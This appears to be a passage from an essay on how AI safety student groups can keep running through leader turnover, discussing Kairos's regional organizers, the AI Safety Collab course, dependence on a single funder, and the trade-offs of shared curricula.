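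Kairos now plans to fund regional organizers, who would each serve a larger number of groups. A regional organizer who stayed for three years could see several sets of leaders come and go at each university. They could remember that a group's governance course had failed in its first year, and introduce the group's new leader to someone nearby who had run a similar course successfully. They could also lead a cohort or train facilitators in a term when a group had nobody ready to do so.

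Kairos also wants to set up residences where organizers can learn from other groups and support them. These could help most with passing on tacit knowledge, because a visiting organizer could sit in on cohorts for two weeks and then lead one. The plans are too new to have results, and residences would take students away from their own groups for a while.

When a leader graduates, the group may lose track of which past fellows were reliable, or who wanted to facilitate but had no time. Talent Commons, a database Kairos is piloting, could preserve some of this knowledge. It shares information about programme participants and job applicants among AI safety organizations, and people can see their own profiles and opt out. But Kairos designed it mainly to help organizations find candidates, so a student group would still need its own list of possible facilitators.

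Kairos has to train its own newcomers too. It had three staff in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year, so at least nine of the 12 joined this year. Its staff may well stay longer than student leaders do, but because most of them are new, Kairos has little institutional memory yet.

### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab takes over more of the work than Pathfinder does. ENAIS ran the 2025 Collab course from August to October, with eight weeks of discussion and an optional four-week project. Groups could choose a technical track based on the AI Safety Atlas or a governance track from BlueDot Impact.

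Local organizers copied an application form, made publicity materials from templates, promoted the program and met keen participants one to one afterwards. AI Safety Collab trained and pooled facilitators, and provided the curriculum and coordination calls. It hoped each group would supply enough facilitators for its own members, and promised only to do its best to cover a shortage.

A group with one active organizer and no facilitators could therefore still offer a course. Under the forgetting model, it would also lose less at a handover, because most of the procedures would stay with AI Safety Collab. But a group that borrows facilitators every term may never learn to run a cohort. It could avoid this by having one of its own alumni co-lead with each borrowed facilitator.

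ENAIS advertised a 63% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 from earlier rounds. The completion rate matches that of the summer 2024 round of AIS Collab Germany. If it comes from that round, it excludes everyone who signed up but never attended. Neither figure measures whether local groups were stronger a year later.

### One funder and one plan

Outside support can help a group survive the loss of its leaders, but it also makes the group dependent on the supporter. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records a grant of $886,285, and the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since committed $50 million to Kairos for two years. If this funding stopped, a group could lose its budget, its mentor and access to Kairos's guides within the same year.

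Replacing the money quickly might be hard. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that most of the available capital has to go through the very few people who can assess projects. It also describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, so more funders may become available. Funding stayed at similar levels when Kairos took over from Open Philanthropy in 2025, which suggests that a planned change of provider need not hurt groups much.

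Each group can reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of the syllabus and the guides it uses, registering as an official club so that it can book free rooms, and planning a version of the fellowship that costs almost nothing. A group that serves dinner to four cohorts could probably run two in a classroom without dinner. Fewer people might come, but the facilitators would keep practising, and the next term the group would have alumni to recruit from.

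Shared plans carry a different risk, which is that many groups may repeat the same mistake. For example, a hundred organizers who use the same syllabus and get similar advice from their mentors may all leave the most popular topic until after half the fellows have dropped out. If no group tried another order, nobody would notice that it works better. A mentor with one year of experience may also pass on a habit that suited only one campus.

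But a new leader who has inherited nothing is usually better off with a tested plan than without one. Sharing may not make everyone think alike, either. *Organizational learning with forgetting* describes a computer model of a single organization whose members forget things. In the model, learning faster from one another often increases both what members know and the variety of their beliefs. This is weak evidence about separate student groups, but it gives some reason to think that groups with high turnover lose more by working alone than by borrowing from each other.

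Groups could share the basic course and each change one part of it. For example, five groups in a region might keep eight weekly meetings while another five try four, with the same readings for the first month. A regional organizer could then compare how many fellows in each format finished and how many led a cohort the next term, and share the results with the next leaders of all ten groups.
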